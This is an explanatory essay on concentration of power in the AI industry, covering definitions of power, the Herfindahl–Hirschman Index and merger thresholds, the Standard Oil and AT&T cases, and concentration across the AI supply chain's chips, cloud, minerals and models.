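# Concentration of power through AI and platform monopolies: definitions, measures and historical precedents

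## Power, concentration and the parts of the AI industry

Concentration of power means that a few people or organisations can settle matters that affect many others. Economists, regulators, political scientists and AI researchers all apply the phrase to the technology industry, especially companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), but they do not all mean the same thing by it. A competition lawyer may be thinking of a search engine that can raise its advertising prices without losing advertisers, while a researcher on the risks of advanced AI may be thinking of a head of government who rules through loyal machines and no longer needs generals or officials to agree. Social scientists have argued for about a century over what "power" covers.

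### Definitions of power

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", in the translation given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005). In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs similarly define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, despite the resistance of others if necessary. Their definition applies to companies and governments as well as individuals.

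Weber's definition does not say how an observer could tell who has power. The American political scientist Robert Dahl proposed a test in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody would say he has power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends the same traffic left or right at a junction does have power, because the drivers would otherwise have gone straight on.

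The test turns into arithmetic. Take the probability that B does something if A makes a certain move, and subtract the probability that B does it anyway:

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has a 0.01 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the professor politely asks Jones to read it, the chance stays at 0.01, so M is zero and the professor has no power of this kind. If the professor threatens to fail Jones, the chance rises to 0.99 and M is 0.98. M can also be negative, which Dahl calls negative power, as when a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the son reliably goes swimming instead.

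A's move also has to come first. Dahl describes a company president whose top officials carry out every new policy at once. The president looks powerful until someone finds out that the head of sales had proposed each policy beforehand.

Dahl's measure of power requires an observable choice, and his critics objected to that requirement. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) describes "nondecision-making", the practice of limiting public decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and procedures. If a council keeps a grievance off its agenda, there is no vote on it, so a researcher who only counts who wins and loses votes will miss the power that kept it off.

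Bachrach and Baratz also denied that power is a possession. In their sense, power requires a conflict between two sides, and one side must comply because it fears losing something it values more than what it gives up by complying. The threat must also be believable. Suppose an armed sentry orders a man to halt, and he halts. If he is a trained soldier who obeys sentries as a matter of course, the gun made no difference and the sentry exercised no power. If the man instead rushes the gate and the sentry shoots him, the sentry has used force rather than power, because he never won the man's compliance. By this definition, counting an AI company's chips does not measure its power.

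In 1974 the political theorist Steven Lukes added a third way in which power works. The powerful may shape what people want, so that no grievance arises and nobody has to keep one off the agenda. Stead and Hobbs describe a similar risk when they warn that whoever controls the AI systems through which people get their information could shape what whole populations believe. The idea is hard to test because, if nobody objects, an observer has to decide what people's real interests are before saying that anyone has led them away from those interests. The anthropologist James Scott raised a different objection from studies of slaves, serfs and peasants, who often pretended to consent in public and voiced their dissent in private. A lack of open objection is therefore poor evidence that people consent or that their wants have been shaped.

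### Power to, power over, and its four sources

These writers all mean power *over* other people. An older sense of power is the ability *to* do something. Thomas Hobbes meant roughly this when he defined a person's power as the present means to some future good, and Hannah Arendt used the word only for people's ability to act together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists still dispute whether power over others is one kind of ability or a separate concept.

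The sociologist Michael Mann, in *The Sources of Social Power*, similarly distinguishes distributive power, which people exercise over others, from collective power, which they gain by cooperating. Most relations involve both. For example, workers and employers fight over wages but need each other to earn a living. Collective power grew enormously in the twentieth century, as better farming and industry allowed the world's population to rise from 1.6 billion in 1900 to almost 7 billion in 2010. The distinction matters for AI because a technology can make nearly everyone more capable while making most people easier to overrule. We can therefore infer little about who will have power over whom from evidence that AI is useful to its users.

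Mann traces power to four sources:

- **Ideological** power comes from meeting people's need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. The medieval Catholic Church is the standard case.
- **Economic** power comes from organising the production, distribution and consumption of goods.
- **Military** power is organised physical violence.
- **Political** power is the regulation of a territory, which in practice means the state.

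Many theorists treat military power as part of state power. G. William Domhoff's *The Four Networks Theory of Power* gives Mann's historical reasons for separating the two, including that many states never controlled all the armed forces on their territory and that armies have overthrown the governments they officially served. No kind of power is dominant in every period, and Domhoff stresses that one kind can turn into another, as when wealth buys political influence or an army seizes a government.

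Mann considered counting modern science as a fifth source of social power but decided against it. Scientists build "great techniques of power", he wrote, but usually in the service of others, as with nuclear energy. This describes AI developers less well than it did physicists, because the organisation that does the research often also sells the product.

### One relation, taken apart

An example from the AI industry illustrates Dahl's vocabulary for describing a particular case. Suppose a start-up trains its AI models on chips it rents from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centres and rents out computing power over the internet.

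The provider's *bases* of power are the resources it could draw on: the chips, the buildings, the contract, and the start-up's data already stored on its machines. Bases have no effect until the provider uses them, and the *means* are the ways of using them, such as raising the rent, moving the start-up down the queue for new chips, or promising a discount. The *scope* is the part of the start-up's conduct that these moves can affect. It might include which chips the start-up writes its software for and where it keeps its data, but probably not whom it hires. The *degree*, which Dahl called the amount, is the change in the probability that the start-up acts in a given way. If the start-up has a 0.1 chance of rewriting its software for the provider's own brand of chip, and a 0.7 chance when the provider offers a large discount for doing so, the degree of power is 0.6. That figure applies only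 to that act and that means.

If a second provider offers the same chips at the same price and the start-up can move in an afternoon, the first provider keeps all its bases of power, but its threats to raise the rent lose nearly all their effect. If the move would take six months, the threats are effective again. The start-up may have power of its own as well, because a provider that earns a large part of its income from one tenant will hesitate to cut that tenant off. The provider may also have subtler kinds of power. Its standard contract may have no place for a term the start-up would like to discuss, and engineers who learned their trade on its tools may come to sincerely prefer them.

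Dahl doubted that such relations could be added up to show which company is the most powerful. He compared a professor who can get ten students to sit an examination on a Friday afternoon with a police department that can stop about half of the illegal parking near his office. The two cases differ in scope, the number of people affected and the change in probability, and he saw no valid way to combine these quantities into one scale.

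### The layers of the AI industry

A *platform* is a service through which other parties reach each other, such as a search engine, an app store or a social network. Platforms tend to grow large because of *network effects*, which make a service more valuable to each user as more people use it. Shoppers go to the app store with the most apps, and programmers write apps for the store with the most shoppers. *Economies of scale* lower the cost per user as the number of users grows. A company that spends a billion dollars training an AI model spends the same amount whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. Either force can leave a market with few sellers even if no seller acts improperly.

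*Compute* means the chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI. It is one part of a longer *supply chain*. In 2025, Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), divided this chain into five layers: hardware, cloud computing, training data, foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many uses) and applications, such as the chatbot ChatGPT. Minerals and chip factories come earlier in the chain.

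Some layers of the AI industry have far fewer important firms than others. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. Stead and Hobbs put its share of AI chip sales at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026, and report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Nvidia's position rests partly on CUDA, its software for programming its chips. CUDA became the industry standard but runs only on Nvidia's hardware, so customers who switch chips must also switch software. Cloud providers also make it harder to switch, because they charge fees for moving data out and offer programs that work only on their own systems.

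Models and applications look more open. Gambacorta and Shreeti counted more than 300 foundation models, though only a handful of firms made them. *The geography of AI firms* (2026), a BIS working paper, uses data on 1,246 AI-producing firms in 32 economies. The largest firms are far fewer, and *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) places them in the United States, China, Taiwan, Korea and the Netherlands. Anyone can also download an *open-weight model*, whose developer has published its trained parameters. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* estimated that the best of these were about four months behind the best closed models.

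The companies that train the most capable models are *frontier developers*. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much compute five of them use, measured in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 chip. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with the account of suppliers in its *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (90% range) | Main source of the compute |
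|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that their order at the top is little better than a guess. The right-hand column, which is more informative, shows that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, although they make two of the best-known families of models. They often rent it from rivals. Google trains its own models and rents chips to Anthropic. SpaceX now does both too, and also rents capacity to Google.

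Such ties can loosen quickly. Gambacorta and Shreeti described a deal that required OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud, but OpenAI now also rents computing capacity from Oracle and CoreWeave.

### Market, inputs and politics

Writers on AI often run together three conditions that can come apart.

Concentration of a *market* means that a few sellers make most of the sales of some product. Economists usually measure it from market shares, for instance with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared shares. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the $167.7 billion cloud infrastructure market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to the research firm Synergy's figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Their combined share was 61%, one point less than a year before, based on the sum of the changes in ChannelNews' *Le marché du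 cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). Newcomers account for some of the change. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX both entered the top ten for the first time.

Concentration of an *input* means that a few actors hold something that everyone in the industry needs, whether or not they sell it. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its data do not capture every chip, so the exact level is uncertain. Shares of compute ownership differ from shares of the cloud market because Meta, for example, owns an enormous stock of chips but has no cloud business, while Anthropic has 2% of the cloud market but owns hardly any hardware. The top AI developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, though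 their share may grow much larger within a few years.

Concentration of *political power* means that a few people make the rules for everyone else and can enforce them. Counting chips or sales does not measure this. TSMC may make nine in ten of the most advanced chips, but it cannot pass a law, and a government that owns no AI chips can still tax or ban the companies that do. A dominant firm may turn its money into political influence, as Domhoff describes, but showing that it has done so requires separate evidence. Stead and Hobbs reserve the term *extreme* power concentration for cases where a few people gain enough power through AI to disempower most others in a way that cannot be contested or reversed.

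Competition economists worry about market power, and other critics worry about control over platforms or the infrastructure beneath them. Some AI researchers argue that advanced AI could let a small group rule everyone else, while their opponents expect power to stay spread among many firms and states. These groups disagree about whether a company can become more powerful than the state, whether AI removes a ruler's need for other people's cooperation, whether a lead in AI lasts, and whether anyone can measure power well enough to settle these questions.

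## Concentration as market power

Competition economists judge a company's market power by whether it could raise prices without losing its customers. A small company that is the only seller of something its customers need can therefore have more market power than an enormous company whose customers would leave if it raised prices. Concentration worries economists because it may allow sellers to charge more, let quality slip or keep rivals out.

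In a market with many sellers, anyone who raises prices loses customers to the rest, so prices stay close to costs. When there are only a few sellers, each produces enough to move the price by itself, and gains by producing a little less. They can also follow one another's price rises without agreeing to, because each can see what the others charge. Sellers can lower quality in much the same way, which matters most where the user pays nothing. A search engine, for example, cannot easily raise a price of zero, but it can show more advertisements. A seller with a large share may then protect it by buying young competitors, or by refusing them an input they need, which economists call *foreclosure*. Buyers may never notice the harm, since they do not see the price they would otherwise have paid.

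A model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838 makes the link between shares and prices exact. Suppose several firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to make while taking the others' output as given. A firm's profit is then highest when

(P − c) / P = s / ε

Here P is the price, c is the firm's cost of making one more unit, s is its share of sales as a fraction, and ε is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. The left side is the firm's profit margin. Multiplying both sides by s and adding up over all the firms gives the market's average margin, weighted by share, which equals the sum of the squared shares divided by ε. If the sum of squares doubles and buyers stay equally sensitive to price, the average margin doubles.

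### The index and its thresholds

The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI) is that sum of squares, with the shares written in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four sellers have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market, the squares of their shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the HHI is the sum of these squares, 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which here is 3.3. Squaring gives most of the weight to the largest firms, so the seller with 40% accounts for more than half of the 3,000 and the seller with 10% for a thirtieth. Divided by 10,000, the index is also the probability that two dollars picked at random from everything buyers spent went to the same seller, which here is 30%.

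If the two smallest firms merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30, and the index rises to 3,400. The increase is always twice the product of the merging firms' shares, in this case 2 × 20 × 10 = 400.

American regulators use these two numbers to decide which mergers to challenge. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines that the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023, classes a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A market of five equal firms scores 2,000 and is above that line, while a market of six scores 1,667 and is below it. The agencies presume that a merger is unlawful if it leaves the market above 1,800 and raises the index by more than 100 points. They also presume this if the merged firm has more than 30% of the market and the index rises by more than 100. The merger in the example meets the conditions for the first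 presumption by a wide margin but not those for the second, because the new firm has exactly 30%. The merging companies can try to rebut the presumption.

The threshold for a highly concentrated market has changed over time. In 1966 the Supreme Court ruled against a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains with 4.7% and 4.2% of sales, in a market with an HHI of about 300. The merger added 39 points. The 1982 guidelines set the threshold at 1,800, the 2010 guidelines raised it to 2,500, and the 2023 guidelines restored it to 1,800. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that the agencies also shifted their emphasis from market power to market structure, and that their guidelines do not bind the courts. The 2023 guidelines stayed in use after the change of administration. As FTC chairman, Ferguson (2025) told the commission's staff in a memo, *Merger Guidelines*, to keep reviewing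 mergers under them, and Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, reported that staff were doing so for AI companies. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treated the guidelines as current that autumn.

Akimitsu's economics paper on the AI supply chain, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration may rise because efficient firms are winning customers. In Cournot's model, for example, suppose that two firms each make a product for $40 a unit, and that buyers would take 100 units at a price of zero and one unit fewer for every extra dollar. Each firm makes 20 units, the price is $60 and the HHI is 5,000. One firm then finds a way to make the product for $10. It expands to 40 units and its rival shrinks to 10, which raises the HHI to 6,800. Buyers now pay only $50, even though the leader's profit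 margin has grown from a third of the price to four fifths.

An HHI of 6,800 would be the same whether the leader grew by acquiring competitors or by other means. An investigator has to find out why the shares changed, and that question is still open for Standard Oil.

### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in Cleveland, Ohio, in 1870 to refine crude oil into kerosene for lamps. According to Epstein, a defender of the company, it had about 10% of American refining by January 1871 and a third by 1873. He says it had also bought 21 of the 26 other refiners in Cleveland by then. The American Action Forum, a free-market advocacy group, estimates that Standard Oil controlled 90 to 95% of American refining by 1880. A market in which one firm has a 90% share has an HHI of at least 8,100.

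Standard Oil's share grew as it bought up rivals, and the rivals sold partly because of its deals with the railroads. Crane's *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* describes the rebates on freight that Standard received from 1868 onwards. It also describes the "drawbacks" of some later years, which were payments Standard received out of the freight charges on its competitors' oil. A rebate might reflect a real saving, since a large shipper can be cheaper to serve, but a drawback is much harder to defend that way because Standard did nothing to earn it.

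The economists Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein proposed a fuller explanation, which Priest (2012), in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, calls the dominant theory. The railroads wanted to stop undercutting one another but could not trust each other to keep a deal. Standard shipped so much oil that it could enforce one. According to Citizendium's *Standard Oil Company*, Standard guaranteed each railroad an agreed share of the freight, so no railroad could gain traffic by cutting its rates. On Granitz and Klein's account, the railroads split the cartel's profits with Standard, whose refining monopoly rested on control of transport because refining itself was easy to enter. Priest thinks none of the existing histories fully explains Standard's success.

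The best-known accusation against Standard Oil was that it sold below cost in one town after another until local competitors failed. McGee (1958) argued that buying the rivals at the outset would usually cost less. A firm with three quarters of a market sells three barrels for every barrel its rivals sell, so in a price war it loses three dollars for each dollar they lose. Once the rivals have gone, higher prices will attract new ones. Standard did buy many of its rivals. McGee's argument weakens if a few price wars frighten other owners into selling cheaply, since the losses then lower the price of many purchases.

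In 1911 the Supreme Court found that Standard Oil had broken the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust law of 1890, and ordered its dissolution into 34 companies. The ruling also established the "rule of reason", according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*. Under this rule a court condemns only unreasonable restraints of trade, so size alone is not an offence. The trial court had already refused to give any weight to lower prices or cheaper operation, and the judges decided the case on evidence that Standard Oil meant to drive competitors out.

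By 1911, Standard Oil had been losing market share to competitors for years. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* puts its share of refining that year at under 70%, after new oil discoveries in Texas, the rise of Texaco and Gulf, and the arrival of Royal Dutch Shell. Other estimates put it nearer three quarters. The decline took about thirty years and owed a good deal to oil discoveries that nobody could have counted on, though people who distrust antitrust law often cite it as proof that markets correct themselves.

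The break-up into 34 companies increased competition less than one might expect. Rockefeller and the other owners received shares in every successor company, so ownership stayed in the same hands, and most of the successors started out in separate regions where they hardly competed. An HHI calculated from the successors' market shares would have fallen sharply in 1911 even though the incentive to compete barely changed. According to the American Action Forum, later research has found little effect on consumer prices. *Titan Agonistes* (2004) reports that Rockefeller's personal fortune tripled after the order, and that the main events of the case produced no statistically significant abnormal returns for shareholders, meaning share-price movements beyond what the general market would explain. Investors seem not to have expected the order to cost them the monopoly's profits.

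Crandall (2016) looked at the most famous cases that the government won against monopolists, including Standard Oil, American Tobacco, the aluminium maker Alcoa and AT&T. Crandall found surprisingly little evidence for the common belief that the remedies at least partly restored competition.

### AT&T

Regulators tolerated the monopoly of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) for decades. By the mid-twentieth century, its Bell System carried nearly all long-distance calls in the United States and most local ones. Federal and state commissions set its rates, and in return the country had one network on which almost everyone could call everyone else. Because call prices were regulated, the company's market power mattered most in the market for equipment. Bell's local companies bought their switches and telephones from AT&T's own manufacturer, Western Electric, and independent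 manufacturers had few other customers.

The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from the rest of AT&T. A 1956 consent decree settled the case. It left the company whole but required it to license its 7,820 existing patents without royalties. The patents came from Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor in 1947. The decree also confined AT&T to regulated communications, which kept it from using the transistor to enter the computer business.

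*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) measures the effect of the patent clause by comparing how often later inventors cited Bell's newly free patents with how often they cited similar patents belonging to other companies. Innovation building on the Bell patents increased outside telecommunications, and young, small companies accounted for much of the gain. The researchers found no effect within telecommunications, because Bell's own companies still bought from Western Electric and an inventor with a better telephone switch had nobody to sell it to.

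The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. Under the resulting settlement, AT&T gave up its local networks to seven regional companies on 1 January 1984 and kept the long-distance business, the factories and Bell Labs. The reasoning was that local service would remain a monopoly, because nobody was likely to build a second set of wires to every home, while several companies could compete to carry calls between cities. A company that did both could use its local wires to handicap its long-distance rivals.

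AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about half by the mid-1990s. Patenting in telecommunications rose, mostly among companies outside the old Bell System. The break-up of the Bell System was only part of the cause, because microwave links and optical fibre were also making rival networks cheaper to build. The regional companies it created later began buying one another, and in 2005 one of them bought AT&T and took its name.

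The AT&T case supports the economists' view better than the Standard Oil case does. The 1984 remedy separated a bottleneck from the businesses that depended on it, whereas the 1911 order split Standard Oil into 34 companies that kept the same shareholders. AI companies that sell computing power to their own competitors are in a position more like the old Bell System's than Standard Oil's.

In *The Problem of Bigness*, a history of antitrust from Standard Oil to Google, Lamoreaux argues that American policy should return to focusing on how large firms behave. That policy became preoccupied with market power after the Second World War, and then with consumer welfare in the late twentieth century. A focus on behavior would allow a company to keep a position it won by innovating.

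### Concentration across the whole economy

Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, found that the largest 1% of American corporations held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% by the 2010s. The rise was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. Industries that spent more on research and information technology became more concentrated, and the industries with the largest increases also grew faster. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann interpret this as evidence of growing economies of scale. Companies that restrict output to raise prices would not usually make their industry grow faster.

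These figures do not measure market power, because they are shares of the whole corporate economy, which includes firms that do not compete with each other, such as railways and supermarkets. They show that large organisations have come to own a larger share of it, which may matter a great deal for politics.

De Loecker and colleagues, cited in Akimitsu's survey of the literature, estimate that the average American firm's markup over marginal cost rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in recent years, mostly among firms that already had the highest markups. Grullon and colleagues found that more than three quarters of US industries had become more concentrated since the late 1990s, and that profit margins had risen without a matching gain in efficiency.

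Several economists cautioned in 2019 against reading too much into such figures. Steven Berry and his co-authors objected to the mid-century habit of inferring market power directly from concentration, and argued for studying one industry at a time. Chad Syverson pointed out that markup estimates based on company accounts rest on strong assumptions, because the accounts don't report marginal cost and researchers have to infer it. Shapiro added that a national industry figure may not correspond to any market in which buyers actually choose.

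Retailing illustrates Shapiro's point. If a national chain opens a shop in a town that had only one grocer, national concentration rises but the town's HHI falls (from 10,000 to 5,000 if the two shops split the trade equally). Akimitsu cites Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, who found that national concentration rose between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell, and Benkard and colleagues, who found that the median HHI fell between 1994 and 2019 in narrow product markets of the kind that antitrust agencies use.

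To define a market, agencies start with a narrow set of products and ask whether one company that controlled them all could profitably raise prices by a small amount, usually 5%. If the increase would lose money because too many buyers would switch to other products, the agencies add those products and ask again. The relevant market is the first set for which the increase would be profitable. Lawyers defending a merger usually want the market defined as widely as possible.

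### The AI supply chain on one index

Specialists on chips, cloud computing and minerals tend to report concentration in different units, which makes the layers of the AI industry hard to compare. Akimitsu put them all on a common scale, the HHI. The figures date from 2024 to July 2026, depending on the source.

| Step | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
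| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | near 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and packaging joins the two. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Gallium is a metal used in some chips, and in its row the index is calculated from the shares of countries instead of firms. The number of "equal-sized equivalents" is 10,000 divided by the index.

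Public argument about competition in AI is mostly about models, which are the least concentrated part of the business on this scale. Akimitsu notes that model use and cloud computing both score below the 1,800 line. Physical inputs score far higher. Packaging, where the leader also has a 90% share, scores the same as refining would have in 1880.

The method tends to give low figures. Where a source groups small suppliers together, Akimitsu keeps them in the total but does not square their combined share, so the 8,100 for packaging is 90 squared. If one company held the remaining 10%, the index would be 8,200. The memory market has just three suppliers, and their shares of 57%, 22% and 21% give its score of 4,174.

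The definition of the market matters more than the arithmetic. Akimitsu argues that the usual objection loses its force here, because each layer is a single technical step that buyers cannot do without or easily replace. This is convincing for lithography but less so for packaging, where the figure is TSMC's share of CoWoS, its own packaging process. Intel and Samsung sell alternatives. If chip designers could switch to those within a reasonable time, the relevant market would be wider and the index lower, but if switching would take years, 8,100 is about right.

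For minerals, the index rises from reserves to mining to refining. Copper scores 745, 1,206 and 2,584 at these stages, and graphite scores 1,833, 6,114 and 8,649. Much of the concentration therefore comes from where countries built refineries, and other countries could build more, though slowly. China has already used its position in gallium to restrict exports, which is more a power to withhold supplies than to set prices.

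### Firms, countries and chips

The concentration index for the model layer depends on what one counts. It is about 1,150 when measured by use. Akimitsu also counts the frontier models each organisation released, using data from Epoch AI, and this gives an index by developer of only about 490 for 2025. Grouping the same releases by country gives 2,977 for 2023 and 5,539 for 2026.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares, can be much higher when calculated by country than by company. If twenty developers each have 5% of the market, the HHI is 20 × 5² = 500. If ten of them are American and ten Chinese, the index by country is 2 × 50² = 5,000. Calculating it this way treats all of a country's developers as one seller. That is reasonable for judging whether the American or Chinese government could cut others off, since a government can give orders to every developer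 on its territory. But it tells a customer comparing prices little, because American developers compete hard with one another.

The score of more than 5,000 is also based on little data. Akimitsu's 2026 sample has only 23 models, up to July, and the paper marks the result as provisional. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones 68. Those two shares alone give an index of about 4,040, and the other 17 models could add little more than 100 points. The layer is highly concentrated by country on either figure, but the 2025 figure of about 4,000 is more reliable.

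The usage score has a different weakness, which is that it relies on one day's figures, those of 20 July 2026, from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models through a single connection. OpenRouter's users have chosen a service that makes switching between models easy. The figures exclude use of the ChatGPT phone app, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's users at around one billion worldwide. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter that month and American developers for 33%. These shares are useful for understanding cost-conscious programmers but are a poor guide to the whole market, which is why Akimitsu labels the score a proxy.

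Spending data from a few years earlier gave a very different picture. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a paper on competition between makers of foundation models, reproduces an estimate that OpenAI took 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. Adding the squares of these shares gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 2,470. But Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models, so one could also count the two as a single seller with 69%, which raises the index to at least 4,810. The market has changed greatly since then.

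Ownership of compute offers a partial check, because chips are easier to count than users. Five companies own 71% of compute, as the previous section described. The largest, Google, holds around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. About three quarters of Google's stock is chips it designed itself, while the other four rely mainly on Nvidia. If Google has 25% and the other four split the remaining 46% evenly, the five contribute about 1,150 points to an HHI. An uneven split or a few large owners outside the five would push the total higher. By this measure, compute ownership is probably a little more concentrated than model use, but it may well be below the 1,800 line.

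The underlying estimates are less precise than they look, partly because Nvidia does not publish what each customer buys. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, and compares the result with the companies' reported spending on equipment. Converting the figures into H100 equivalents adds uncertainty because it uses each chip's peak speed, while real performance depends on the task.

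An HHI of ownership does not measure market power, because some owners do not rent out all their computing capacity. Meta has no cloud business, and Epoch AI notes that even Google keeps part of its capacity for its AI laboratory and other products.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) measures concentration by counting relationships between organisations instead of sales. Cen and colleagues started from 36 model developers, searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 for deals, investments and partnerships, and calculated an HHI from each organisation's share of these ties. Compute and hardware was the most concentrated part of the supply chain at 0.054, or 540 on the usual scale, followed by models at 360. These scores are much lower than Akimitsu's because a $100 billion supply contract counts the same as a minor partnership, and Cen and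 colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would raise them. Both studies find hardware more concentrated than models, but Cen and colleagues cover chips and minerals less thoroughly because their search began with model developers.

They also found that the top tenth of organisations took a growing share of all ties, even though many new organisations were joining. But the effective number of equal players, the reciprocal of the HHI, also drifted upwards, which on its own would suggest less concentration. Both can happen when a few leaders sign more deals while hundreds of tiny firms appear at the edge of the network. The answer to whether the AI industry is concentrating can therefore depend on the measure chosen.

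### Why foundation models may concentrate

Current shares of the model market are a poor guide to its future. Korinek and Vipra argue that the cost structure of foundation models pushes the market towards fewer sellers. One reason is economies of scale in training, which favour the developer with the most customers. Another is economies of scope. The same model can write code, plan holidays and check contracts, and adapting it to each use costs far less than training it, so a developer that enters a new line of business has already paid for most of the product.

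The number of developers a market can support falls when the cost of competing grows faster than the surplus available to cover it. Suppose customers' payments leave $30 billion a year after running costs, and each developer must spend $5 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can support six developers. If the surplus doubles while the cost of staying at the frontier triples, it can support four. Korinek and Vipra report that the compute used to train leading models had grown about fourfold a year over the previous 15 years, and spending on it about threefold, but they do not claim to know whether costs or the surplus will grow faster. Spending has continued to climb. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its budget for 2025. Not all of this is a fixed cost, since about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went on serving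 customers.

Their comparison is with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered, most lost money for years, and then one or a few survivors took the market and began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra see some of the same forces in AI, but not all of them at the same strength:

- *Network effects* are weaker, because one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT.
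- *Data from users* helps developers improve their models, but it is not the main source of better quality, and a lagging firm can catch up if each extra piece of data is worth less than the last.
- *Inertia* works much as it did for the platforms, because people tend to stay with the product they know.

AI adds a source of concentration that platforms did not have, because a developer with better models can use them to build the next ones faster and extend its lead. Whether such leads last depends on the pace of research as much as on markets.

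However, Korinek and Vipra saw the market become more competitive while they were writing. Their first draft, in September 2023, described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of its competitors. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had overtaken the original GPT-4, and users comparing the two top-ranked models side by side preferred the leader only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra wrote that if competition stayed that fierce, there would be little reason to worry about concentration. The fragmented usage that Akimitsu found in 2026 suggests that competition has stayed fierce, at least among programmers who can switch easily.

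Korinek and Vipra's other concern is *vertical integration*, in which one company controls successive stages of production. This can lower prices, since customers may otherwise pay the profit margins of both a chip maker and a model developer. But it also gives a company that owns the chips a reason to withhold them from rivals. Korinek and Vipra worried especially about Microsoft, which was building its own competing models while OpenAI still relied solely on Microsoft's cloud.

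The merger guidelines do not fit well when a large firm licenses a start-up's technology and hires its staff instead of buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection AI $650 million for a licence and hired its co-founders and most of its staff. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Each start-up survived as a legal entity. The agencies calculate the increase in concentration from the product of the two firms' market shares. Inflection's share was close to zero when Microsoft hired the people who might have increased it, so the formula would have shown almost no increase.

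## Power over a platform

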